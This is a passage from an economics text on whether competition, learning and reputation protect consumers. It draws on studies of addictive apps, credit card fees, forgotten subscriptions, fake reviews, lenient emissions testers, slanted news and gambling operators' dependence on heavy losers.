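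The apps compete much as the coffee carts did with pastries, except that they do it by lowering quality. This is a counterexample to the hope that new entrants will protect users, since a monopoly treats them better here. The result depends on the apps taking time from each other. If Fay had hours to spare, one app could gain time without another losing it. In the phone experiment, people who set limits spent about half of the time they saved on other phone apps, which suggests that apps do compete for some of the same time. This does not show that entry has made actual apps more addictive. Testing that would require comparing the same app's design before and after a strong rival appeared.

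In Ichihashi and Kim's model, limiting how long people can use platforms could make the services less addictive and leave users better off, because a platform gains less from holding attention it isn't allowed to use. Platforms also choose less addictive designs when they can charge for the service, since people pay for what the whole service is worth to them. Users may still prefer free services, however, because the subscription fee can offset what they gain from the better design.

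### When nobody wants to leave alone

Some people use a platform mainly because everyone else does. Suppose a student would want 40 dollars to give up an app for a month while her friends stayed on it, but would pay 15 dollars for the whole university, herself included, to be without it. Her preferences are consistent, and she may have excellent self-control. Being the only one missing is worse for her than everyone using the app or no one using it. If the other students feel the same way, they will all keep using an app that they would pay to have removed for everyone.

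*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with college students who used TikTok and Instagram, in which the students' answers had real consequences. Both platforms made students better off by economists' usual measure of a product's benefit, which holds other people's use fixed, but worse off once the measure included the harm to people who don't use the platform. Large shares of active users preferred a world without the platform.

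This result casts doubt on the large estimates, mentioned earlier, of what a single platform is worth to Americans. If those estimates hold other people's use fixed, they include compensation that people would want only because others would stay on the platform. College students may be an extreme case, since so much of their social life runs through the same few apps, and the result may be weaker among older adults.

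By the definition used here, the platform isn't exploiting the student, because she would choose to stay again, fully informed and on reflection, as long as her friends are there. But she is still stuck, and the remedies for weak self-control don't help her. If she limited her own time on the app, she would be the one who misses out. A rival could offer a more pleasant app, but she would have to persuade her friends to move with her, and if they did, anyone who stayed off the new app would be left out.

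## Whether consumers learn to avoid bad deals

A gym member who has paid for five months of visits she didn't make has learned something about herself since joining. Most models of hidden charges and weak self-control follow a customer through a single contract, so they leave out what she does the next time. Defenders of markets can reply that repeat buyers notice their losses and change what they buy, so sellers who profit from mistakes lose revenue and have to improve. Economists rely on the idea that people learn well beyond consumer protection. Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2013) point out in *Learning in the Credit Card Market* that economists often justify the assumption that people choose well by supposing that people have learned to.

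Consumer learning discourages sellers from offering bad deals only if buyers notice their losses, change their behavior, and reduce the seller's profits by doing so. Any of these steps may fail.

### What a buyer can learn from

People learn most easily from consequences that come often, come soon and have an obvious cause. Products differ a great deal in this respect.

| Bad deal | How often it happens | When the loss shows | Is the cause obvious? |
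|---|---|---|---|
| Late fee on a credit card | Up to once a month | On the next statement | Yes, the bill names it |
| Forgotten subscription | Every month | On the statement, for anyone who reads it | Yes, once noticed |
| Very sweet or fatty food | Several times a day | Over years | Hardly |
| Slot machine | Every few seconds | At once, but mixed with wins | Over a year, yes; over an evening, less so |
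| Approval from strangers online | Many times a day | Perhaps never | Hardly |

The nurses in the study that Akerlof and Shiller cite gained 3.35 pounds every four years, or about one gram a day. That is too little for anyone to feel or to trace to a particular snack.

Slot machines give faster feedback than almost any other product, but players can learn the wrong lesson from it. If Ann thinks a machine is due to pay and keeps playing long enough, it will pay, and she will think she was right. Carl already knows that he loses, so he learns nothing from another loss, and the irregular wins may strengthen his urge to play.

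Consumers therefore have difficulty learning to avoid deals that exploit their evolved reward weaknesses. Credit card fees are much easier to learn to avoid, and most of the evidence on learning is about them.

### Late fees on credit cards

Agarwal and colleagues followed about 128,000 accounts at a large American bank every month from 2002 to 2004. The accounts were of different ages, so the researchers could trace fees over more than three years of a card's life. Holders of new accounts paid about 14 dollars a month in fees for paying late, exceeding the credit limit or withdrawing cash, and these fees fell by about 75 per cent over four years. About 27 per cent of new accounts incurred a late fee in any given month, compared with 19 per cent after a year and 7 per cent after four years.

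Cardholders also forgot what they had learned from paying fees. Someone who had paid a late fee last month was 40 per cent less likely than average to pay one this month, but a fee paid a year ago made almost no difference. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the effect shrinks by 10 to 20 per cent each month, which would leave 7 to 28 per cent of it after a year.

The drop in fees doesn't seem to come from people opening cards when they are short of money and then recovering financially. Credit scores showed no such recovery, and fees fell just as steeply among people who had used less than half their credit. Nor did people simply stop using the card after paying a fee. Those who had just paid a late fee were especially likely to make their next payment more than two weeks early, which looks like vigilance. Still, the researchers couldn't observe what anyone knew or noticed, and they call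 their findings "suggestive correlations".

Consumers also become more attentive after prompts that cost them nothing. In *Limited and Varying Consumer Attention* (2014), Stango and Zinman found that bank customers who answered survey questions about overdrafts were less likely to pay an overdraft fee that month. The Turkish overdraft messages worked in a similar way, but only briefly.

People who stop paying late fees on their credit cards may be automating their payments rather than learning to remember them. *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?* (Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019) examined about 243,000 British cards opened in 2013 and 2014 with five issuers. The share of cards with a late fee fell from 6 per cent in the first month to 2.5 per cent by the twenty-third. All of the fall came from people who set up an automatic payment, which is free on every British card.

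| Cardholders | Share of cards | Monthly chance of a late fee |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic payment from the start | 14.4% | Close to zero throughout |
| Automatic payment set up later | 21.4% | About 18% at opening, then close to zero within months |
| Never set one up | 64.1% | About 7% throughout |

Among people who paid a late fee and carried on paying by hand, the chance of paying another stayed at about 20 per cent a month. Most didn't learn from a second fee either, and only about a quarter of those who paid one then switched to automatic payment. Those who kept paying by hand weren't obviously short of money, as they repaid more each month than those who switched (about 260 pounds against 185) and had used less of their credit. But they tended to live in poorer, less educated areas.

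In their first draft, Gathergood and colleagues concluded that consumers don't learn to avoid late fees. Referees objected that setting up an automatic payment could count as learning, and the published version avoids the word. The referees had a point, but the distinction still matters for how long the improvement lasts, because memory fades by 10 per cent a month or more and automatic payment doesn't depend on it. The British result doesn't refute the American one, because automatic payment was still rare in the United States in 2004. Gathergood and colleagues suspect that the people who were good at remembering to pay then are the kind who would set up automatic payments now.

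In an experiment reported in *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers*, Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues made it harder for new cardholders to find the option of automatically paying only the minimum. Fewer people enrolled in automatic payment of any kind, and missed payments rose, which supports the view that automatic payment is important.

People who avoid late fees by automating their payments can also end up paying more interest. After people in the British study set up an automatic payment, usually for the minimum, the share of the balance they repaid each month fell from about 55 to 28 per cent. Gathergood and colleagues don't claim that automatic payment caused the whole drop. Late fees are at least listed separately on the bill, and a person who has stopped paying them may feel that the problem is over.

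Store credit cards show how much practice matters. *Behavioral Cross-Selling* (Robinson, Russel and Shi, 2025) uses credit bureau records for a million Americans. Store cards, which work only at one retailer or a few related ones, hold 17 per cent of the balances in the sample but account for 45 per cent of the missed minimum payments. Among people with several cards, nearly half of the missed payments on store cards were avoidable, because the person had paid more than necessary on another card that month. These lapses were more common on cards that people used less often, as one would expect if people were forgetting to pay.

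### Payday loans

A payday loan is a small loan that falls due on the borrower's next payday. In the United States, a typical one costs $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks, an annual rate of 391 per cent. Many borrowers take out another loan as soon as they repay the last, and critics say lenders profit because people wrongly expect to get out of debt quickly.

Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested how well payday borrowers predict their own borrowing in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, with 1,205 customers at 41 branches of a lender in Indiana. On average, customers predicted a 70 per cent chance that they would take another payday loan in the next eight weeks. State-wide records showed that 74 per cent of those given no incentive to stop borrowed again. Before releasing the results, the researchers asked 103 specialists how far off borrowers' predictions would be, and the average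 guess was 30 percentage points.

The least experienced quarter of payday borrowers, who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points, while the rest were right on average. Allcott and colleagues suggest that payday borrowers learn well because the stakes are high, the feedback is clear and they face the decision repeatedly. But the study compares different people at different levels of experience. Some newcomers who misjudged themselves may have left after a loan or two, which could partly explain why the experienced group was more accurate.

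The experienced borrowers predicted their own borrowing accurately but wanted to borrow less. The researchers offered 100 dollars to anyone who stayed out of payday debt for eight weeks, and asked borrowers how much guaranteed money they would take instead. A borrower might think the offer would cut her chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 per cent. She would then expect to collect the 100 dollars half the time, which is worth 50 dollars, but she would also give up some loans she would have wanted, which costs her about 10. If she has no self-control problem, the offer is worth about 40 dollars to her. If she values it more highly, she must see some benefit in being discouraged from borrowing. On average, borrowers valued the offer 30 per cent above this kind of benchmark, even though its uncertainty should have made it less attractive, and 54 per cent said they "very much" wanted extra motivation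 to avoid payday debt.

So these borrowers learned from experience to forecast accurately, but about three-quarters of them still borrowed again. In the terms used earlier, they went from naive to sophisticated customers, which protects them from contracts that rely on bad forecasts but not from temptation or need.

### Subscriptions people forget

Customers can keep an automatically renewing subscription for months without making any decision. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) examines what happens when they have to decide, using records from a large American payment card network for ten popular services. When a card expires or goes missing, the customer usually has to enter the new card's details to keep a subscription, so doing nothing ends it instead of renewing it.

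Subscription services lost about 2 per cent of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8 per cent a month around the time subscribers' payment cards were replaced. Spending on groceries and petrol recovered fully once the new cards arrived, so the replacement itself doesn't explain the losses. They suggest that many people had been paying for something they no longer wanted.

Einav and colleagues modelled subscribers who consider cancelling only in some months. They estimated that the chance of doing so averaged 18 per cent a month, so a typical subscriber would go five or six months between decisions. Compared with customers who paid attention every month, this inattention raised sellers' revenue by 87 per cent on average, from 14 per cent at one service to 230 per cent at another. A second model, which assumed that customers paid full attention but found changing their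 subscription a nuisance, put the average gain at 120 per cent. The data fit both explanations, though the researchers think inattention is the stronger force. Either way, these customers had not learned to cancel despite being billed every month.

Sellers can also plan on customers forgetting. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) models the length of a trial period as a tool for managing customers' attention. Some sellers also make it harder to cancel, which is a form of manipulative design.

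The main weakness of these estimates is that they hold the original subscribers fixed. Some people would never sign up if they foresaw that they would forget. Strulov-Shlain, an economist who discussed the paper at a Federal Trade Commission conference, agreed that much of the sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but thought it unclear how bad that is.

*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) provides some evidence on whether consumers learn to avoid bad deals. The experiment offered over a million readers of a European newspaper subscriptions that either renewed or ended automatically after a promotional period. According to the experiment's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, readers whose subscriptions had ended could resume them the next time they met the paywall. Automatic renewal cut the number who signed up by 35 per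 cent. It helped the newspaper in the short term but left it with 23 per cent fewer subscribers over 20 months.

This is the best evidence here that customers can discipline a seller. Most of these readers seem to have known that they would forget, and they stayed away. But the newspaper could see that it was losing subscribers only because it ran both offers side by side. A firm's accounts show the renewals of forgetful customers but not the people who never signed up, so a seller that doesn't experiment could go on losing customers to a practice that seems profitable. An experiment at one newspaper also can't show how buyers treat the ten services in the American study, which differ so widely that buyers may not treat them all alike.

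### Why the market may not change

Even if every customer learns, a firm's income from customers' mistakes can stay the same. Suppose a bank's customers each stay four years and pay 160 dollars in penalty fees in the first year, then 100, 60 and 40. Each customer's fees fall by three-quarters, as in the American data. But if 250 people join and 250 leave every year, the bank always has 1,000 customers and collects 90,000 dollars a year.

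Whether learning stops firms from hiding fees depends on how quickly customers learn compared with how quickly new ones replace them. In the hotel example, hiding the parking fee is profitable as long as more than a quarter of guests are naive. If guests take one year to learn about the fee and remain customers for five, a fifth of them are naive at any time, and hotels stop hiding it. If learning takes two years, two-fifths are naive and hotels keep hiding the fee.

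Learning may even lead firms to pursue new customers. Gathergood and colleagues observe that late fees are mostly charged soon after a card is opened, which gives issuers another reason to compete for new accounts with low introductory rates and cash rewards. A customer who has learned to pay on time then has little reason to complain, since newer customers' fees help pay for her offers.

Customers who do get angry may switch sellers without pushing any seller to change. If two banks charge the same penalty, and each loses 50 annoyed customers a month to the other, neither has a reason to drop it. Retailers seem to face even less pressure over store cards, since Robinson and colleagues found that people were about as likely to use a store card after missing a payment as before. Retailers also seem to know which areas have more forgetful customers. Among firms in the same industry, those in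 areas with more avoidable missed payments were more likely to offer a card and tended to offer bigger sign-up discounts.

### What experience corrects and what it deepens

Consumers learn best from experience when charges recur and are clearly labelled and priced. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the frequency of late fees halves in about six months for middle-aged cardholders, eight months for older ones and a year for the young. High earners learn more than twice as fast as low earners. Most British cardholders who switch to automatic payment do so within about a month of their first fee. Because better-off people learn faster, those who keep paying are increasingly the people who can least afford to, though the total paid may be shrinking.

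People also get better at forecasting their own behaviour, as the payday borrowers show, but they may not change it. Some products can become harder to give up the more people use them. Phone use is partly a habit, and people can want a product more as they use it, as did the drinkers who developed an alcohol disorder. Drinkers can also develop tolerance, needing more to get the same effect. Such customers may learn exactly how the habit harms them while continued use makes it harder to stop. Those who find stopping easy leave, so a growing share of the seller's sales goes to people who can't stop.

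## Reputation, reviews and repeat purchase

A customer who learns to avoid a bad deal protects herself, but she protects other people only if the seller cares about losing her business. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, work out how much a seller must stand to lose for honesty to be more profitable than cheating. They assume that no court enforces promises and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, which makes their sellers as unscrupulous as any in Akerlof and Shiller's book.

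### What an honest seller has to lose

A coffee roaster sells beans to a regular customer who can't tell good beans from poor ones until she drinks the coffee. He charges enough to earn 2 dollars a year from her on top of his costs, which include an ordinary wage for himself. At 10 per cent interest, 2 dollars a year for ever is worth 20 dollars today, because 20 dollars in the bank would pay the same. If he sells her poor beans at the full price, he saves some money once and she never comes back, so cheating her pays only if it gains him more than 20 dollars. Write π for the yearly premium, r for the interest rate and G for the one-off gain from cheating. Honesty pays if:

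π / r > G

At 20 per cent interest, he would have only 10 dollars to lose. He would also have less to lose if she bought beans once in ten years, since the next premium would be so far away.

Price competition can destroy this protection. If rivals push the price down to cost, the premium disappears and the roaster loses nothing by cheating. Customers who understand this stop believing promises about quality and pay only for what they can check in the shop, so no roaster sells good beans. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers therefore refuse to buy at a price too low to keep the seller honest.

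A premium of 2 dollars a year should attract new roasters. Customers wouldn't trust a lower price, so the roasters compete by spending money on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as a sign with the firm's name, advertising, or a carpet cut to fit the shop. Entry stops when each roaster has sunk 20 dollars per customer, because his 2 dollars a year is then only a normal return. Honesty can therefore survive in a competitive market, since free entry doesn't have to remove the margin over running costs, though Shiller is right that a firm with no margin is under pressure to cheat.

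On this account, heavy advertising is a good sign because it shows that the firm has a lot to lose. But in the model of "free" bank accounts by Heidhues and colleagues, banks spend the revenue from hidden charges on things like advertising and branches. A customer who sees an expensive branch can't tell whether the bank would lose that investment if it cheated her, or whether it paid for the branch by cheating earlier customers. Such spending is evidence of honesty only in a market where cheated customers find out and leave.

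### Where reputation stops protecting buyers

Reputation disciplines sellers only if buyers notice the harm, blame the right seller, tell other buyers and can go elsewhere. Klein and Leffler assume all of this is easy. In their model, customers talk to one another at no cost, so a firm that cheats one of them loses them all.

Real buyers don't always punish cheating. If half the people the roaster cheats never notice, he risks losing an average of 10 dollars on each instead of 20. If a café blends his beans with those of four other roasters, its customers can't tell whose beans were bad, and he bears only part of the loss. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that forgetful buyers and a steady supply of ignorant new ones increase the gain from cheating, so the premium has to be higher. A restaurant beside a cathedral may never be able to charge enough to make honesty worthwhile. A subscriber who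 forgets to cancel keeps paying, however poor the service.

Even if buyers do all four things, reputation doesn't help Carl. Klein and Leffler define cheating as delivering less than the seller promised, and a slot machine delivers the odds Carl expects. A casino has reason to avoid a reputation for rigged machines, because players would go elsewhere, but it has no such reason to turn Carl away.

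Klein and Leffler also describe returning customers as satisfied ones, which makes sense for hamburgers but not for every product. A smoker who has bought the same brand for twenty years can switch brands but finds it hard to quit. The manufacturer must maintain its quality or lose her to a rival, as the theory predicts, but she may still wish she had never started. Her loyalty shows that she prefers this brand to others, not that she would choose to smoke on reflection.

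Repeat purchases can indicate satisfaction, dependence or sometimes just forgetfulness. Sales records rarely show which, unless something interrupts the purchases, as replaced payment cards did for subscriptions.

### Do reviews work?

Online reviews should help with what used to be the hardest step, telling strangers. Luca's *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* tested whether they affect sales by matching restaurants' Yelp ratings with their revenue in Washington State tax records. Good restaurants would do well even without Yelp, so the study compared restaurants with nearly the same average rating but different displayed ratings. Yelp rounds the average to the nearest half star, so a restaurant averaging 3.24 stars is shown with 3 and one averaging 3.26 with 3.5. Since diners think almost equally well of the two, a jump in revenue at the rounding point must come from the display.

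Luca found that an extra Yelp star raised a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9 per cent. According to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011), the data covered Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009, and ratings made no difference to the revenue of chain restaurants. This fits Klein and Leffler's theory. A chain has already spent heavily on a name that tells diners what to expect, while reviews now let an independent restaurant earn a reputation without that spending.

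For a restaurant that takes in 500,000 dollars a year, an extra star in its review rating is worth 25,000 to 45,000 dollars in revenue, which gives the restaurant a reason to fake good reviews as well as to earn them.

### The market for fake reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) examines how sellers on Amazon buy good ratings. In 2020, about 23 Facebook groups operated on an average day, each with roughly 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews a day, though the same people often belonged to several groups. A seller asks a member to buy the product, post a five-star review and claim a full refund through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of products, the seller also offered a commission, on average 6.24 dollars.

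To make the reviews look genuine, the sellers tell reviewers to search for the product by keyword instead of following a link, ask them to wait about ten days before posting, and encourage long reviews with photographs. Because the reviewer buys the product, Amazon labels the review a verified purchase.

He and colleagues followed about 1,500 products whose sellers had asked for fake reviews. The number of reviews per week roughly doubled, and the average rating rose but fell back within two to four weeks. Sales stayed higher for longer, then dropped after sellers stopped buying reviews. To check that the fake reviews caused the extra sales, the researchers used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletions benefited much less from them, and their products sold worse than those of sellers who had bought at other times.

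In theory, fake reviews need not mislead people overall. A good new product with no reviews may be unable to attract its first buyers, and some theorists have shown that sellers of good products could have the most to gain from buying reviews, since genuine praise would follow. But Sherry He and colleagues found that after sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, even for new products, and that these reviews dwelt on poor quality. Ratings are an imperfect measure of how well buyers did, as the researchers acknowledge, but this is what one would expect if many buyers had been deceived.

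Competition seems to encourage fake reviews, because the pressure that makes a good rating valuable also makes a false one valuable. Luca and Zervas's *Fake It Till You Make It* uses reviews flagged as suspicious by Yelp's filter as a proxy for fakes, and reports that they were more common for restaurants with low ratings and for those with more close competitors. This evidence is indirect, since the filter makes mistakes.

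Amazon deleted about half of the reviews for the products in the study, and seems to have chosen them well, but this took more than 100 days on average. By then the seller had already made the extra sales. A platform needs shoppers to trust its ratings, but fake reviews may also bring it more sales or higher prices.

### The American rule against fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission has had a specific rule against fake reviews since 21 October 2024. According to Mondaq's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance*, it forbids businesses to create, buy or sell reviews that misrepresent who wrote them or what the writer experienced. It also forbids them to pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Penalties can reach 53,088 dollars per violation. In Klein and Leffler's terms, the rule adds a fine to the 20 dollars a cheat already stands to lose, but only if the cheat is caught.

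Enforcement began slowly. On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted only one earlier case in which the FTC had alleged a breach of the rule, against Growth Cave. The FTC also withdrew an earlier order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool.

Legal 500's *FTC's Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) describes two more cases that the agency brought in October 2026. The FTC accuses Digital Forensics, which offered help to victims of sexual blackmail, of having employees post fake praise and paying other people, including rideshare drivers, to write more. It also alleges that the company sent unhappy customers to imitation Better Business Bureau websites that would never publish their complaints. In the other case, the FTC says many of the reviews cited by GovAssist, a passport service,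 were fabricated, but it doesn't allege a breach of the rule. The relevant provisions apply only to those who wrote, bought or sold the fakes, and the complaint doesn't identify who did.

Sellers can make average ratings misleading by selectively publishing genuine reviews. In November 2026 the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay 100 million dollars to settle several FTC claims, including one about reviews. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle claims it deceived U.S. shoppers* (2026), the complaint alleges that Shein automatically approved four- and five-star reviews with words such as "comfy", but put lower ratings with similar wording through extra screening that could delay or block them. It also alleges that Shein suppressed reviews of returned items. Shein admits no liability, and ConsumerAffairs' *Shein agrees to $100 million settlement over shipping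 and product reviews* notes that a judge still has to approve the deal.

These cases show that the rule has some force, but nobody has yet shown that fake reviews have become rarer. A few lawsuits a year may not worry many sellers when the Facebook groups alone carried thousands of requests a day.

### Customers who want the wrong answer

In the cases so far, sellers have hidden the truth from buyers who wanted it, but some customers want the truth distorted. In New York State, car owners choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. An owner whose car pollutes too much wants it to pass, because a failure means paying for repairs, while other people breathe most of the fumes.

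*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer after failing his car. The state limits what garages can charge, so they can't compete freely on price, and leniency is one of the few other ways to attract customers. Pass rates don't prove that any particular test was dishonest, and garages in crowded areas might attract different cars. But it is hard to explain why garages lost customers after failing their cars if owners weren't shopping for a pass.

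All four of Klein and Leffler's requirements hold here. The owner sees the result at once, knows which garage produced it, can tell his friends and can easily go elsewhere. Reputation works, but the garage earns a good one by being lenient. If a returning customer is worth 20 dollars to the garage, it loses that amount when its honesty drives him away.

Credit ratings have the same structure, and Akerlof blamed competition for inflating them. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, tested this using the growth of Fitch, which became a serious rival to the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies gave companies higher ratings. Those ratings also became worse at predicting defaults and less closely matched the interest rates that investors demanded. If the companies had simply become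 safer, the ratings would not have lost accuracy.

The evidence is less settled than Akerlof's account suggests. Fitch's market share didn't grow at random across industries, and Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found that the link between its share and higher ratings disappeared once they controlled for lasting differences between industries. Both studies cover ordinary corporate debt, not the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crash. Competition may have inflated ratings, but the emissions tests provide firmer evidence of the mechanism.

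### Newspapers that agree with their readers

A car owner with a false pass harms other people, but a reader with a slanted newspaper may mislead only himself. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, model readers who dislike inaccuracy but also dislike being contradicted. Let t be the truth, b what a reader believes and n what the paper reports. The reader's displeasure is:

χ(n − t)² + φ(n − b)²

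χ measures how much a reader minds inaccuracy, and φ measures how much he minds contradiction. The report he likes best is an average of the truth, weighted by χ, and his belief, weighted by φ. Suppose the economy didn't grow this year and every reader believes it grew by 4 per cent. If the two weights are equal, readers are happiest with a report of 2 per cent. A monopoly newspaper reports 2 per cent, and two rival papers report the same figure at a lower price.

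The result changes if readers disagree. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly between a 4 per cent fall and a 4 per cent rise. A single newspaper that sells to everyone reports no growth, which is true. Two rival papers report a 3 per cent fall and a 3 per cent rise, which is more extreme than even their most committed readers would like. They do this because the more their reports differ, the less they have to compete on price. Someone who read both could work out the truth, but few people would pay for a paper that annoys them.

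Readers can get slanted news even if they care only about accuracy. In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that readers who can't check a story will reasonably trust a newspaper more when it agrees with what they already believe. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy then has a reason to slant its reports towards those beliefs. The bias shrinks if readers soon learn what really happened, as they do with weather forecasts, and competition can then help reduce it.

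Competition among advisers improves their advice only if clients prefer accuracy when they choose an adviser and can recognise it afterwards. Someone buying a used car wants a mechanic who finds every fault, but when the state requires a test of the car he already owns, he wants a mechanic who will pass it. A client's preference is harder to identify when one adviser serves many purposes, as a financial adviser or an AI assistant does, because the client may want the truth about his pension but reassurance about his spending.

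When clients prefer the wrong answer, adding competitors won't help, but changing who chooses the provider might. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested such a change in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For some factories, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and the researchers had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice away from the factories.

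## Revenue from heavy and compulsive users

Klein and Leffler's roaster treats a customer well because he wants her future business. In some industries, one heavy user brings in as much revenue as dozens of ordinary customers, and some heavy users wish they could stop. A firm in such an industry loses the most when customers who would be better off leaving do leave.

Suppose a betting site has 100 customers. Ninety-five of them lose 5 dollars a month each, and five lose 200. The site takes 475 dollars from the 95 and 1,000 from the five, so 5 per cent of its customers bring in 68 per cent of its revenue. If it capped each customer's losses at 50 dollars a month, its revenue would fall from 1,475 dollars to 725.

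Suppose there is an identical rival, and only the first site adopts the cap. Light customers spend far less than 50 dollars, so the cap gives them no reason to switch. Say one heavy user in five wants help to stop. The capped site keeps one of its own heavy users and wins one from the rival, at 50 dollars each, but its other four leave. It now earns 575 dollars and the rival earns 2,075. To match the 1,000 dollars it used to earn from heavy users, the capped site would need 20 who want a cap, but the two sites together have only ten heavy users. Its two capped customers can also keep spending at the rival's site when they reach the limit, as Mollie could at another casino.

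The cap costs a site with a rival 900 dollars and would cost a monopolist 750, so most of the loss comes from depending on heavy users rather than from competition. Competition has more effect on whether the site survives, because a site that earns only a normal profit would probably have to close.

### Heavy use and harmful use

The simplest measure of a business's dependence on heavy customers is the share of revenue from its top 1, 5 or 20 per cent of customers. But a high share doesn't show that anything is wrong. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, cite a study of 339 American companies in which the top 20 per cent of customers brought in 67 per cent of sales on average. A bookshop may earn much of its income from a few people who read three novels a week and don't need protection.

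Spending on a harmful product can also be spread evenly among its users. Forrest and McHale imagine 1,000 gamblers who each spend 200 pounds a week. Many of them may be in serious trouble.

To judge exploitation, we need to know how much revenue comes from people who would reject their own use on reflection. The nearest available measure is the share from people who exceed a clinical threshold. The Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard nine-question questionnaire, includes a question on whether respondents have felt that they might have a problem with gambling. Their answer is close to the considered judgement that the definition of exploitation requires. Spending above low-risk guidelines is a poorer measure. In Australian research cited by Forrest and McHale, only 7 to 12 per cent of gamblers who exceeded such limits experienced harm.

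Company records show what people spend but not whether they want to stop. Surveys can cover both, but people remember their gambling badly. When researchers asked 514 customers of an Australian betting site how much they had won or lost in the past 30 days, only 4.1 per cent came within 10 per cent of the true figure.

### What the gambling data show

The most recent American figures come from a Bloomberg analysis reported in Wilkins's *Damning Analysis* (2026). The least active two-thirds of bettors account for 2.7 per cent of sportsbooks' estimated revenue. Sportsbooks could lose about 60 per cent of their estimated revenue without the customers who deposit money hundreds of times a year. The article's headline attributes almost all the revenue to problem gamblers, but the analysis groups people by how much they bet, not by whether they have a gambling problem.

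Most bettors in the analysis lost about 39 cents of each dollar they deposited, while the top 1 per cent of depositors lost about 78 cents. The heaviest bettors could have lost more without making worse bets, because people who can't stop betting lose more of each deposit by playing for longer. If a sportsbook keeps a tenth of every stake on average, roughly the share kept in Connecticut, a person who bets a 100-dollar deposit and keeps betting whatever remains will have lost about 41 dollars after five rounds and 79 after fifteen.

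Forrest and McHale had more precise data. Seven operators gave them transactions for 139,152 British accounts over the year to June 2019. They ranked customers by the total amount staked.

| Customers | Least staked in the year | Share of operators' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | £70,176 | 37.4% |
| Top 5% | £12,420 | 66.9% |
| Top 10% | £4,568 | 79.0% |
| Top 20% | £1,389 | 89.2% |
| Bottom 50% | Any amount | 0.5% |

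The top 5 per cent bring in almost the same share as the five heavy users in the invented example. But Forrest and McHale point out that many people in the top 20 per cent were not worryingly heavy gamblers, since some lost only about 100 pounds in the year. By contrast, the study's figures imply that the average account in the top 1 per cent lost about 10,000 pounds, compared with about 275 pounds for the average account overall. That is about a third of the median British household's disposable income of 29,400 pounds.

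They ranked customers by stakes because about a tenth finished the year ahead. If they had ranked them by losses, the biggest losers would have accounted for more than 100 per cent of revenue, since their losses also paid for other people's winnings. But the share of stakes exaggerates how much revenue depends on the heaviest users. Rose (2026) reports in *New Study* that the top 20 per cent of American online casino players place 95 per cent of the money bet. In Britain, the top 20 per cent place 96 per cent but bring in only 89 per cent of revenue.

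The British data cover accounts, not people, so someone who loses heavily on three sites appears as three gamblers with smaller losses. Operators may therefore depend more on heavy users than the table shows. The seven operators held 85.5 per cent of regulated online betting but only 37.5 per cent of online slots, casino games and bingo, so the results are less certain for those games.

A study for the Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services (2024) asked about gambling problems, classed 1.8 per cent of adults as problem gamblers, and estimated how much of each product's revenue came from them.

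| Product | Share of revenue from problem gamblers |
|---|---|
| Lottery products | 12.4% |
| Online casinos | 21.4% |
| Casinos on land | 36.6% |
| Sports betting | 51.0% |
| All legal gambling | 21.5% |

These estimates rely on what people remembered spending. The 51 per cent also depends on the answers of a fairly small number of problem gamblers, because only about a tenth of adults had bet on sports in the past year. "At-risk" gamblers, who made up 4.9 per cent of adults, provided another 49.1 per cent of all revenue. A headline could therefore accurately attribute 21.5 per cent of the state's gambling revenue to problem gamblers, or 70.6 per cent to problem and at-risk gamblers combined. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024) names only problem gamblers in its headline, but the 90 per cent it reports includes at-risk gamblers.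 Some at-risk gamblers might regret their spending, while others might defend it.

### Whether the biggest spenders are in trouble

Heavy and compulsive gamblers only partly overlap. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a review, describes a Finnish survey in which the top 4.2 per cent of gamblers by spending accounted for half of all spending. Only 29 per cent of these top spenders were problem gamblers, and more than half of all problem gamblers were outside the group. In *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, a study of 945 online casino players, the 248 who scored as problem gamblers deposited less than the others. They may have had less money or also used other sites.

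Researchers also disagree about whether the biggest spenders are rich. Wilbur, who worked on an online gambling study that Clark describes for the University of California, suggests that much of the spending comes from wealthier "whales", while the people with the most problems are probably lower-income "minnows". If so, a firm could earn most of its money from people who can afford to lose it and still do most of its harm to people who bring in little revenue.

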